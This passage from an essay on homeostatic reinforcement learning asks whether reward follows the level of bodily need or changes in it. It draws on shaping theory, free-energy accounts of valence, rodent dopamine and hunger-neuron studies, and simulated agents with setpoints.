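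Learning need not separate the readings either, even though an animal has to discover the best behaviour before it can follow it. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning methods, an agent that receives a shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive it but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Here the potential is −D. With the reward −(1 − γ)D₁, −D is also the total an agent would get if its drive stayed at D forever. So an animal that learned from the level of its need, but initially expected every need to last forever, could learn and behave just like one that learned from changes.

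In practice, artificial agents rarely start with such convenient expectations. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier work in simulated agents with bodies to control. The reward based on the difference in drive performed best. Engineers may therefore have a reason to prefer it, and evolution may have favoured it too, but an agent's learning speed is poor evidence of how anything feels.

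The shaping result also covers adding a constant to every reward in an unending task. If Φ has the same value k in every state, the extra reward is always −(1 − γ)k. With γ = 0.9 and k = −100, the animal gets an extra 10 on every step. On the level reading, the reward would then be 10 at the setpoint and 6 at a drive of 4. On the change reading, it would be 10 in every steady state, however needy the animal. The animal's best behaviour would be the same in each case.

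The setpoint therefore determines where drive is lowest, but calling that state neutral requires a further assumption. With the extra 10, the view that reward follows the level of need is close to that of Epicurus, who held that the restored state was the greatest pleasure. The unaltered view that reward follows the change in need is closer to Plato's. The behaviour of thirsty people could not have settled which philosopher was right.

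### Tasks that can end

Adding a constant can make a difference once the agent can die. So can the choice between the two readings. If the task stops after w steps, the sum on the change reading has one more term:

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γʷ⁻¹D_w) − γʷD_w

This term does not arise in Keramati and Gutkin's proof because the paths in it end at the setpoint, where D_w is 0. An animal that dies in need receives negative reward as its deficit grows but never gets the relief that would have offset most of it. The extra term acts as a penalty for dying that grows with the animal's drive at death.

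Suppose that an animal can either live forever at a drive of 4 or die after a single step at a drive of 10, with no reward or punishment after death. With γ = 0.9, the totals are:

| Choice | Change reading | Level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Long deprivation | 0 | −40 |
| Early death | −6 | −10 |

An animal would choose to live if it learned from changes in need, but to die if it learned from the level of need. Animals generally try to stay alive in hard conditions, which might therefore seem to support the view that reward follows changes in need.

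But the change reading is not much better at making continued life more rewarding than death. By the formula for unending paths, an animal that starts at its setpoint can never earn a total reward above 0, because D₀ is 0 and everything else is subtracted. If it could die suddenly, without any rise in drive beforehand, its total would be 0. That equals the total for a life spent permanently at the setpoint and is higher than the total for any life that includes a bout of hunger.

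Whether an agent gains by dying early depends partly on how it can die. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulates a four-legged animal that has to eat two kinds of food. It begins with both nutrients close to their setpoint of 0 and dies if either goes beyond −1 or +1. Its reward is 100 times the fall in drive, which is the squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its joints. If it starves from the setpoint to the limit in one nutrient, it therefore loses 100 points before discounting. The penalties for posture and movement would favour an early death if dying carried no penalty of its own, but here the animal can die only through a large rise in drive that it never gets to reverse.

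A programmer who makes reward follow the level of need can get a similar effect by adding a *survival bonus*, b, to the reward at every step of life. Living permanently at a drive of D is then worth (b − D)/(1 − γ), and immediate death is worth 0. If b is 5 and γ is 0.9, a life at a drive of 4 is worth +10 and one at a drive of 6 is worth −10. The agent therefore prefers death only when its permanent drive would be above 5.

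This looks like a real zero point, because the agent's choices reveal it and adding a constant to the reward for living moves it. It also lies away from the setpoint, so an animal could have unmet needs and still have a life above zero.

However, a penalty of 50 at death produces exactly the same behaviour as the bonus of 5. The bonuses for a life that ends after w steps add up to 50 − 50γʷ, which is a fixed 50 minus the discounted penalty. A step at a drive of 4 scores +1 with the bonus but −4 with the penalty, and with the penalty no moment of life scores above 0. The agent's choices therefore show how it ranks staying alive against dying, but not whether its moments are good or bad.

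That ranking gives a zero for valence only if we assume that the agent assigns death the value 0. There is a good argument that death has zero *valence*, since the dead feel nothing, but it doesn't follow that an animal's motivation treats death as 0. Natural selection presumably favours animals that avoid dying even when their lives are going badly, which would work like a large penalty for dying. In reinforcement learning, the 0 after the end is a convention. If a programmer also added the constant to an imaginary reward for every step after the end, the agent would behave as it did before the constant was added.

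Yoshida and Man (2025) argue in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* that homeostatic parameters are "not arbitrarily defined" but fundamental to whether the agent can stay alive and function, which is another reason to take these zeros seriously. Their argument is more convincing for the limits than for the setpoint. In one of their simulations, the setpoint for energy is 0 and the run ends if either of two agents leaves the range from −1 to +1. Moving a limit changes which agents survive, whereas an agent with a setpoint of 0.1 would aim for a different energy level but probably survive just as well with regular food.

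Yoshida (2018) had earlier derived reward from the probability of surviving many steps. A simple way to do this is to make the reward for each step the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. A 99% chance scores about −0.01, a 90% chance about −0.11 and certain survival 0. This zero doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it marks perfect safety, so the reward for any real animal would always be negative.

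### Valence as a rate of change

The proof of equivalence is about behaviour, so theorists can still argue on other grounds that feelings follow change, as Freud did in the 1890s. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) explains that in his first model of the mind, rising drive tension produces unpleasure and its discharge produces pleasure. Solms has since connected feeling with uncertainty. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* reports his view that bodily arousal responds to "fluctuations in expected uncertainty". This also ties a bodily feeling to change, but arousal can accompany pleasure or displeasure, so it doesn't determine which of them is felt.

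*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) presents the most explicit theory of this kind. *Free energy* is a number that is never smaller than the surprise of what an agent senses, given its model of the world. Roughly, it measures how badly the model fits. The paper defines valence as the rate at which free energy falls, so valence is positive when the fit is improving, negative when it is getting worse and neutral when it stays the same.

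Using the rate at which surprise changes, instead of its level, avoids the problem that the zero point of surprise depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a healthy person's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the curve's height. At 37 °C, it is about 0.23 if we measure in Celsius and 0.81 in Fahrenheit, because spreading the curve over more degrees lowers it. The change of units adds the same 0.59 at every temperature, so it doesn't affect how surprise rises and falls.

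Joffily and Coricelli also distinguish emotions by whether the rate at which free energy changes is speeding up or slowing down. An agent feels hope when free energy is falling faster and faster, and happiness when the fall is slowing. It feels fear when free energy is rising faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise is slowing. It feels relief when free energy stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and starts to rise.

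In their theory, the agent takes negative valence as a sign that the world has changed, so it becomes less certain of its beliefs and learns faster from new evidence. Positive valence has the opposite effect. Adding a constant to valence without changing anything else in the agent would make it learn at the wrong speed, even in a world that wasn't changing. This zero is therefore less arbitrary than the zero of reward in an unending task. But it separates a model that is getting better from one that is getting worse, and doesn't show whether the animal has what it needs.

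The theory has the same problem with steady states. Joffily and Coricelli accept that a neutral state may involve high or low surprise, so severe pain that doesn't change would be neutral. They calculate valence separately at each level of the agent's model, from raw sensation up to abstract beliefs, so a patient could feel bad about the prognosis while the pain stayed constant, but the pain itself would still be neutral. *How mood tunes prediction* helps a little more by treating mood, a person's overall sense of how things are going, as an expectation about how free energy will change. A patient who expects no improvement could then be in a low mood, but because of that expectation rather than the pain.

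In 2021, Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed another zero point, based on a quantity they call *affective charge*. In *Born to act*'s summary, valence is positive when an agent reduces its errors at an accelerating rate and negative when the rate is slowing down. Hesp and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation, but *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* notes that it is still unclear which brain mechanism could carry it out.

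If we treat distance from the setpoint as the error, the theories disagree about a chilled person in a warm bath:

| Error | Level reading | Valence as the rate | Valence as change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and constant | negative | neutral | neutral |
| Falling faster and faster | negative | positive (hope) | positive |
| Falling at a steady rate | negative | positive | neutral |
| Falling more and more slowly | negative | positive (happiness) | negative |
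| Zero and constant | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The fourth row is the most useful for testing them. A bath warms a chilled body more and more slowly as the body approaches the temperature of the water, and according to Cabanac, the pleasure fades during this time. This fits a valence that follows the rate of warming, which shrinks but stays positive. If valence followed the change in that rate, it should turn negative while the person is still warming up.

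A defender of affective charge could answer that people expect warming to slow down. In *Losing Ourselves*, the agent compares how fast its error is falling with how fast it expected the error to fall. Valence is then zero when the error falls at the expected speed, and warming up slowly is unpleasant only to someone who expected to warm up faster. This makes valence a kind of prediction error, so two people in the same bath, with the same temperature and setpoint, could be on opposite sides of zero if they expected to warm up at different speeds.

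### Cocaine and a setpoint that moves

So far the setpoint has been fixed while drive changed. Keramati and Gutkin suggested in 2014 that a setpoint that adapts to experience might explain drug tolerance and addiction. They and their colleagues developed this idea into a model in *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (2017). In the model, cocaine is rewarding because it quickly corrects a deficit in a regulated quantity in the brain. Repeated use slowly raises the setpoint for that quantity, which then stays raised for a long time.

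A rise in the setpoint changes what counts as reward. In an invented example, drive is the square of the deficit and a rat starts 2 units below its setpoint. Weeks of cocaine raise the setpoint by 4 units, so without the drug the rat is 6 units below it.

| Dose | Reward before the shift | Reward after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 6 | −12 | 36 |

A dose of 6, which used to overshoot the setpoint far enough to be punishing, is now the most rewarding of the three. The rat also needs three times as much cocaine as before to reach its setpoint. In the model, this is why rats with long daily access to the drug take more and more of it.

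Inferring the higher setpoint only from the higher intake would be circular, but the paper offers some other evidence. The model also accounts for the loss of dopamine D2 receptors in addiction, and the researchers confirmed some of its new predictions about cocaine-taking in rats.

With a moving setpoint, reward also depends on whether a shift in the setpoint counts as a change in drive, an issue that didn't arise in the original equations. When the setpoint rises from 2 to 6 units above the rat's drug-free state, drive in that state rises from 4 to 36. If this counts as a change in drive, the rat loses 32 points as the setpoint shifts, and the rewards still add up as they did in the proof. If reward includes only the change in drive that each dose causes, the rat loses nothing when the setpoint shifts. Like the agent that earned reward for relief without losing any as its need grew, it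 can then go on collecting larger rewards while its drug-free state gets further from the setpoint.

In that second case, the rat's life is worse after addiction on the level reading, because the rat is at −36 between doses, down from −4. On the change reading, with the shift left out, its life is better, because each dose brings more reward than it did before the addiction.

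## Brain recordings of value that depends on need, 2009–2025

Since 2009, neuroscientists have recorded brain activity in rats and mice while changing what the animals' bodies lacked. These recordings might show whether reward depends on an animal's level of need or on changes in that level, which behaviour alone may not reveal. If homeostatic reinforcement learning is right, the brain should recalculate the value of salt, water or food as the body's state changes. Whether that value changes sign or only size also matters for the zero point.

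### A cue for salt that became attractive overnight

The 1984 experiments had shown that rats like very salty water when their bodies lack sodium. In 2009 Amy Tindell and colleagues tested whether a cue for salt also changes in value before the animal can discover that salt now tastes good. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment. Rats with normal sodium levels learned that one tone was followed by an infusion into the mouth of water three times as salty as the sea, another by sugar water, and a third by nothing. Only the sugar tone caused strong firing in the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the forebrain that passes on signals about reward.

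The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. When they heard the tones again, without receiving any salt, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone. Responses to the other two tones did not increase.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue that rats could approach, a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound. Twelve rats learned that the lever came before an equally salty infusion, which arrived whether or not they touched the lever. They turned away from the lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that signalled sugar water.

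After at least 50 pairings, the rats received the same kind of drug treatment. The first time the salt lever appeared the next day, they went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although water that salty had never tasted good to them. Over 80% also made positive facial reactions towards the end of the lever's presentations. When they later tasted the salt, they made 40 times as many positive reactions as on any earlier day, but the lever became no more attractive. The lever lost much of its attraction once their sodium levels had recovered.

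A control lever that signalled nothing stayed unattractive to the rats, so the deficiency had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

### Why a stored value is not enough

Many reinforcement learning methods store one value for each cue and change it only through prediction errors. A rat that learned this way would assign the salt lever a negative value. It would learn nothing about salt from the deficiency, so the value should stay negative until the rat tastes salt again, and then rise gradually. The rats' behaviour at the first presentation contradicts this prediction.

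Zhang and colleagues keep the stored value but combine it with a positive number, κ (kappa), that represents the body's present state. κ is 1 if the state is the same as during training and greater than 1 if the relevant appetite has grown. The model can multiply the stored value by κ or add the logarithm of κ to it. The table shows the results of both versions for a stored value of −1.3, which the paper uses in its simulations.

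| κ | Multiplying by κ | Adding log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2.6 | −0.61 |
| 4 | −5.2 | +0.09 |
| 5 | −6.5 | +0.31 |

Multiplying the salt cue's negative value by κ, which grows with the need for salt, makes the cue more repulsive. A negative κ would make the value positive, but it would also reverse the ranking of different salt solutions, so that the most disgusting became the best. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer addition when a value has to change sign.

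The model adds the constant, log κ, only to salt and its cues, so salt can overtake sugar, whose value stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward in an unending task would not change which actions are best. The model does not connect zero with a setpoint, because log κ is zero in whatever state the animal was trained, even if that state was severe deficiency.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain the reversal without a separate κ if the animal remembers which outcome the cue predicts and not just how good that outcome was. Suppose the lever predicts a dose of 4 units of sodium and drive is the square of the deficit. At the setpoint, the dose would raise drive from 0 to 16, a reward of −16. At a deficit of 10, it would lower drive from 100 to 36, a reward of +64. The sign changes at a deficit of 2, where the dose would leave the rat as far above the setpoint as it had been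 below. The rat needn't have tasted salt while deficient, provided its brain can already evaluate a deficit it has never had.

But many homeostatic agents don't make this calculation before they act. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, the agents calculate reward from their present sodium level but choose actions by stored values. One agent had learned to stop drinking a lithium solution when it had enough sodium. After it became deficient, it had to take an exploratory drink to discover that the taste was rewarding again. An agent like this would fail Robinson and Berridge's test. Yoshida and colleagues suggest a "partially model-based" alternative, in which an agent can predict its own internal state but has to learn about its surroundings. To pass the test, such an agent would also have to remember which cue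 goes with which change in the body.

Real rats don't always make the calculation either. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-deficient rats performed actions that had previously produced salt only after they had tasted salt while deficient. In other experiments, deficient rats did press more often on a lever that had been paired with salt. They think a distinctive cue explains the different results. If so, need can immediately change how attractive a cue is without changing the remembered value of an action.

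### Dopamine and the taste of salt

If dopamine neurons carry the prediction error, and reward depends on need, their activity should depend on need too. In 2016 Jackson Cone and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats' nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region that receives many dopamine fibres. Salty water infused into the mouth increased dopamine when the rats were deficient in sodium, but caused no change from baseline when they had enough. The increase did not depend on whether the rats had tasted salt while deficient before.

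The response to a *cue* for salt developed much more slowly. It appeared only after the cue had been paired with salt many times while the rats were deficient in sodium, and from then on only when they needed sodium. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine release in the accumbens caused the instant attraction in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, but it does not rule that idea out, because the two experiments used different cues and training.

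Duriez and colleagues fitted their homeostatic agents only to rats' choices between sodium and potassium salts, then compared the agents' prediction errors with recordings like these. This tests the model better than fitting it directly to the dopamine data would. In five of Cone's rats, the last five of ten salt infusions caused less dopamine release than the first five, and the agents' prediction errors shrank too.

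The match is weaker evidence for a setpoint than it seems. The example agent in the paper has a setpoint of 212 units. With that setpoint, an agent that started at 2 units and gained 0.38 per infusion, as in this simulation, would correct less than 2% of its deficit in ten infusions. If the other agents had similar setpoints, their errors must have shrunk mainly because the agents learned to predict the salt, which would also happen in a model without a setpoint. The comparison also scales the response to the first five infusions to 1 for both rats and agents, so it tests only the proportion by which the response fell.

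When sodium is plentiful, the model gives salt a negative prediction error, but the rats' recorded dopamine stayed at baseline. Duriez and colleagues suggest that baseline release may be too low to fall further.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of six rats. A tone was followed by sugar water on three-quarters of trials and by salty water on the rest. When the rats' sodium levels were normal, the neurons' activity rose for sugar and fell below baseline for salt. A day after the rats received a sodium-depleting drug, salt produced large peaks in activity, higher than those for sugar.

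This change of sign in the signal doesn't necessarily mean that the value changed sign. If sugar is worth 1 and salt 0, the tone predicts an average of 0.75, so salt produces a prediction error of −0.75 even though its value isn't negative. If sugar were worth 6 and salt 5, the tone would predict 5.75, and the error for salt would still be −0.75. So if dopamine carries the prediction error, its baseline marks the value the animal expected, which needn't be the boundary between good and bad.

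Sodium depletion also reduced the dopamine response to sugar, although the rats licked just as much of it. One possible reason is that salt had become valuable, so the tone now predicted something better on average. Another is that needs compete, so a lack of sodium makes relieving hunger less rewarding. Yoshida and colleagues cite Ozawa and colleagues (2025) for an example of such competition in behaviour that a homeostatic model can reproduce.

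### Thirst, satiety and water in the blood

In other recordings, need changed only the size of the response. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that Hsu and colleagues found in 2020 that depriving rats of water amplified their dopamine response to a cue for water. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that water itself caused a large rise in dopamine in the accumbens of thirsty mice and a much smaller one in sated mice. Both findings are compatible with a value that shrinks towards zero as thirst disappears. Under the drive equation, however, water should become punishing at the setpoint, and neither finding shows dopamine falling below baseline.

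In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (2016), Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues let hungry rats fill up on either food or sugar solution before choosing between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever one the rats had filled up on, but rose for sugar after they had filled up on food. A single energy setpoint can't easily explain this rise, since a full rat should need sugar less. The result looks more like sensory-specific satiety.

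The recordings that most resemble drive reduction come from Grove and colleagues, who followed individual dopamine neurons in the midbrains of mice. Thirsty mice could drink water for five minutes. While they licked, 22% of the neurons became more active. Later, after the bottle was removed and as the water was reaching the blood, 39% became more active. How strongly a neuron responded to licking did not predict how strongly it responded later.

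The later signal depended on changes in the blood. When naive thirsty mice drank a salt solution that ultimately dehydrates the body, dopamine neurons responded during drinking, but their activity did not rise later. Putting that solution directly into the stomach reduced activity overall. Injecting water into the abdomen activated many neurons, and injecting concentrated salt reduced the activity of many of the same neurons to below baseline. Mannitol, which makes the blood more concentrated without adding sodium, also inhibited them, so they were responding to the concentration of the blood rather than to sodium itself.

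Homeostatic reinforcement learning distinguishes a drink's estimated effect from its real effect, and the two signals seem to correspond to these. In thirsty mice, the later signal also changes in the direction the theory predicts, rising as the blood returns to normal and falling as it gets more concentrated. The evidence near the setpoint is less clear. The theory predicts a negative reward once an animal has no deficit left, whereas water in the stomach produced a smaller response in mice that had not gone without water. But those mice may have been slightly thirsty, and Grove and colleagues did not measure how far each animal was from a setpoint.

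### Why dopamine does not separate level from change

Dopamine neurons don't seem to signal a need continuously while it lasts. Verharen and colleagues compared ten sodium-depleted rats with eleven controls and found no difference in a marker of recent activity in the midbrain regions that contain these neurons. Grove and colleagues artificially activated thirst neurons in sated mice, which made the mice drink eagerly when they had water. Without water, the activation hardly changed the activity of their dopamine neurons, but it amplified those neurons' later response to water.

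This seems to favour the change reading, on which steady need has a reward of zero. But a prediction error would also be zero during steady need on the level reading, because the animal expects the need to continue. With γ = 0.9, a drive that stays at 4 gives a reward of −4 at every step and an expected total of −40. The prediction error at each step is

−4 + 0.9 × (−40) − (−40) = 0

Now suppose that drive unexpectedly drops to 2 and the animal expects it to stay there. The error on the level reading is

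−2 + 0.9 × (−20) − (−40) = +20

The change reading gives an error of 0 for steady need and +2 for the drop. Both readings predict a quiet baseline and a burst of activity at relief. The predicted bursts differ tenfold in size, but nobody knows how much dopamine corresponds to one unit of drive, so a recording can't show which size is right.

### Hunger and thirst neurons

Neurons that respond to need itself may be more informative. *AgRP neurons*, in the hypothalamus, are active when an animal is short of food, and activating them artificially makes a sated mouse eat. Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice learned to avoid flavours and places paired with activation of these neurons. Hungry mice came to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibition of the neurons. Mice also avoided places paired with activation of thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain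 structure that senses the concentration of the blood. Betley and colleagues described the neurons' activity as a negative teaching signal, meaning that animals learn to do whatever reduces it.

These results fit the level reading best, because activity that signals a need seems to be bad for as long as it continues. They don't exclude the change reading, since switching the neurons on also makes their activity rise, and mice might avoid whatever accompanied the rise. A better test would be to activate the neurons long before a mouse entered a place and keep their activity constant until well after it left. If the mouse still learned to avoid the place, that would be evidence for the level reading.

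AgRP neurons also become less active before the animal has eaten anything. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes a brief drop in activity when an animal detects signs of food, including its smell, and a longer drop as the animal becomes full. Seeing or smelling food doesn't reduce the body's deficit, so the activity of these neurons can't depend only on how far the body is from its setpoint. It seems to reflect both the present deficit and a prediction that the deficit will soon shrink.

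If this activity were the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's equations, an animal could be rewarded for looking at food it never gets. For example, the activity might fall from 10 to 3 when food appears and return to 10 one step later, when an experimenter takes the food away. On the change reading, with γ = 0.9, the animal gains 7 and then loses 6.3, a total of +0.7. It also does better on the level reading, because its drive is lower for one step. An animal may learn that the food never comes, and then the sight of it should no longer lower the activity. Until then, the signal can be close to its minimum while the stomach is empty, so any zero point based on these neurons would differ from the setpoint.

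The early drop makes it hard to explain why animals keep eating. If they eat only to stop an unpleasant signal, they should lose interest once food has largely stopped it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that activating AgRP neurons before food is available makes mice eat more after the activation has ended. The paper attributes this to a lasting effect of the hunger neurons that makes eating more rewarding. By contrast, activating thirst neurons for an hour before water was available had no effect on later drinking, although activating them while water was available made mice lick 508 times on average, compared with 3 for controls.

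Thirst is therefore a better example of an aversive signal that an animal drinks to remove. But the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* says only that activating thirst neurons may produce an aversive state. Mice avoid this activation, which is evidence about their motivation but does not show how the activation feels.

### Dopamine, liking and feeling

The same distinction applies to dopamine. Berridge and Robinson argue in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that liking does not depend on dopamine. If they are right, a dopamine signal could rise from below baseline to above it without any change in pleasure.

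Salt becomes more pleasant to sodium-deficient rats, judging by their facial reactions, but dopamine may not be the cause. When Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, sodium-deficient rats still wanted salt. When they inactivated the accumbens altogether, rats started drinking salty water less often but licked about as many times in each bout as before. Researchers often treat the length of a bout as a sign of how much an animal likes a taste. Verharen and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons detect the change in salt's appeal but that the change must originate elsewhere in the brain.

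Facial reactions are more direct evidence of liking than dopamine, but they don't switch cleanly from negative to positive either. In Robinson and Berridge's salt-deficient rats, aversive reactions to the salt fell to less than half their previous level but did not disappear. Positive reactions were far more common than aversive ones, so it is reasonable to say the rats liked the taste overall. At some milder deficiency, the two kinds of reaction would presumably be more evenly matched, and whether the total was positive or negative would depend on how much weight each kind was given.

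The ventral pallidum recordings don't show where displeasure turns into pleasure either. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a neuron's firing rate can't go below zero, so weak firing to the salt tone before the deficiency could mean that the tone was repulsive or merely that it had no appeal. Researchers would have to compare recordings with ratings like those Cabanac collected from people to find out which firing rate corresponds to a neutral feeling, and rats can't provide such ratings.

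## Artificial agents built with setpoints, 2013–2026

Neuroscientists have to infer a rat's setpoint for sodium from its behaviour and physiology. In an artificial agent, a programmer chooses the setpoint, and anyone with the code can read the agent's drive and reward at every moment. This makes it much easier to examine whether the setpoint marks a real boundary or whether another number would have worked just as well.

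### Building an agent with a need

The programmer chooses internal variables, such as battery charge, temperature or simulated energy, and gives each one a setpoint. Rules set how each variable runs down over time and how events such as meals restore it. A drive function combines the variables' distances from their setpoints. The agent's neural network receives the internal variables along with what the agent senses of its surroundings, so it can learn to act differently when energy is low. During training, the reward at each step is usually the fall in drive.

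Yoshida (2025) describes a very small agent of this kind. It has one energy variable with a setpoint of 0, and drive is the square of energy's distance from that setpoint. Energy falls by 0.05 at each step and rises by 0.12 when the agent gets food, so a step with food produces a net gain of 0.07. The table gives the reward for one step, multiplied by 1,000.

| Energy before the step | Reward without food | Reward with food |
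|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | −4.9 |
| −0.05 | −7.5 | +2.1 |
| −0.10 | −12.5 | +9.1 |

At the setpoint, eating and not eating both bring a negative reward, because eating raises the agent's energy above the setpoint and not eating lets it fall below. To keep its energy roughly steady, the agent has to eat on about 42% of steps, and it gets a series of small gains and losses in reward, never a steady zero.

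*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* points out that the internal state of Keramati and Gutkin's original agents changed only when they acted, so an agent that had reached its setpoint could stop acting permanently.

In *Hedonic Value* (2013), Cos, Cañamero and colleagues made the value of a reward depend on the agent's motivational state, instead of defining reward as the fall in drive. They found that the form of this dependence strongly affected how well the agent adapted to different distributions of resources and how stable its simulated physiology remained.

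### A simulated animal with two foods

In 2024, Yoshida and colleagues simulated a more demanding case, a four-legged animal that has to learn to move its own legs. It has eight motorised joints and lives in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. Twenty times a second, its network receives 27 numbers about its posture and joints, 40 about the distance and direction of food, and 2 about its internal levels of a "red" and a "blue" nutrient. The network then sets the force at each joint.

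Both nutrient levels fall by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball adds 0.1 to the level of the nutrient that matches its colour. An animal that starts at the setpoint and eats nothing reaches the fatal limit of −1 after about five and a half minutes. To keep its levels steady, it must eat a ball of each colour roughly every 33 seconds. Training took up to 150 million steps, or about 87 days of simulated time.

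The animals learned to walk to food and to choose the colour they were short of. They were not rewarded for walking itself, which was useful only because the food was elsewhere. But need may not have been the only influence on their gait, because they also received a small penalty for tilting.

Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether such animals also resemble real ones over longer periods. Biologists who study nutrition give an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients and measure how much it eats. Suppose an animal given a free choice eats 10 units of red and 10 of blue, and then has only a food that is 80% red. It can't hit both targets exactly. Researchers have described three ways animals compromise.

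| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the joint target | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Make the excess of red equal the shortage of blue | 16 | 4 |
| Eat until blue reaches its target, ignoring red | 40 | 10 |

The simulated animals produced three patterns of nutrient regulation that biologists had seen in locusts. The reward function was the same for all three, and only the metabolism differed. When the two nutrients ran down independently, the animals stayed close to the joint target. When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the surplus and the shortage came out equal. When the body discarded all surplus of the red nutrient and never ran short of it, the animals regulated only the blue one.

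When the food was mostly red, however, the animals with independent nutrients ate more than the theory predicts. During training, they had always looked for blue balls when they were short of blue, and they seem to have kept doing so in the test, although balls of both colours now contained the same mixture.

In a further experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept the metabolism and setpoints the same but weighted errors in blue up to 16 times as heavily as errors in red. As the weight on blue increased, the animals' behaviour shifted from the first compromise in the table towards the third. On some foods, too few animals survived the test to give an average worth reporting.

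The weights can also determine whether a meal is good or bad, as the choice of units did for a hungry and thirsty animal's salty snack. Suppose an animal with a red level of +0.1 and a blue level of −0.4 eats a ball that adds 0.08 red and 0.02 blue. Ignoring the penalties and the decay, the reward is about −0.7 with equal weights and about +2.7 with a weight of 16 on blue.

### Fatigue, separate learners and robots

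The agent in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* operates in continuous time and must find four resources at fixed places. It can't run above one level of muscle fatigue or walk above a higher one, and after too long without sleep it can only sleep. Its drive function is given from the start, but it has to learn how its actions affect its body. The main evidence that it succeeds is a set of maps showing that the discounted drive it expects from each location is lowest near whichever resource it lacks. A 2024 version of the model gave similar results. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, a 2025 preprint, adds anticipatory responses that change gradually from trial to trial and disappear when the challenge no longer follows the cue.

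These agents use a single learner for all their needs. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the agent's next action. These divided agents regulated their internal variables better than agents with one learner, and coped better when the environment changed. Each learner has its own zero of reward, so one may receive positive reward while another receives negative reward, and the sign of the total again depends on how much weight each learner's reward is given.

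Homeostatic rewards can also produce long chains of behaviour. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent in Crafter, a survival game, learned to forage, fight and build shelters. The foragers in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* stock up when resources are sparse. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* models desert lizards with an agent that moves to warmer or cooler places while managing its energy, water, safety and mating. Its designers made a "cautious" version by giving safety priority over the other needs. There has been less work on physical machines, but the 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues cites a test in which homeostatic reward worked in a real-world system.

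Research in 2026 has moved from single setpoints towards ranges. In August, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a framework called "interoceptive AI", in which an agent's internal state affects its reward, what it learns and what it attends to. According to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, the framework's developers test agents in *EVAAA*, a virtual world with predators, changing temperatures, and day and night. The agents earn reward for keeping satiation, hydration, temperature and damage within viable ranges. The developers warn that regulating an internal state is not evidence of experience.

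*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also uses preferred ranges, but subtracts a penalty for leaving them from a reward for performing a task. An agent with a task reward of 5 and a penalty of 3 has a total of +2. If the programmer had set the reward for the same performance at 1, the total would be −2. Even if the penalty has a well-founded zero, the zero of the total also depends on the one the programmer chose for the task reward.

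*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines bodily and task needs in one motivational signal, a weighted sum of missing energy and time pressure. The signal is zero only when the agent has full energy and no time pressure, so a fully charged agent with a deadline still has a need.

### Helping a partner

Yoshida and Man asked when an agent with needs of its own would help another. In their simplest simulation, modelled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, two agents each have high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, and it can either eat or pass food to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

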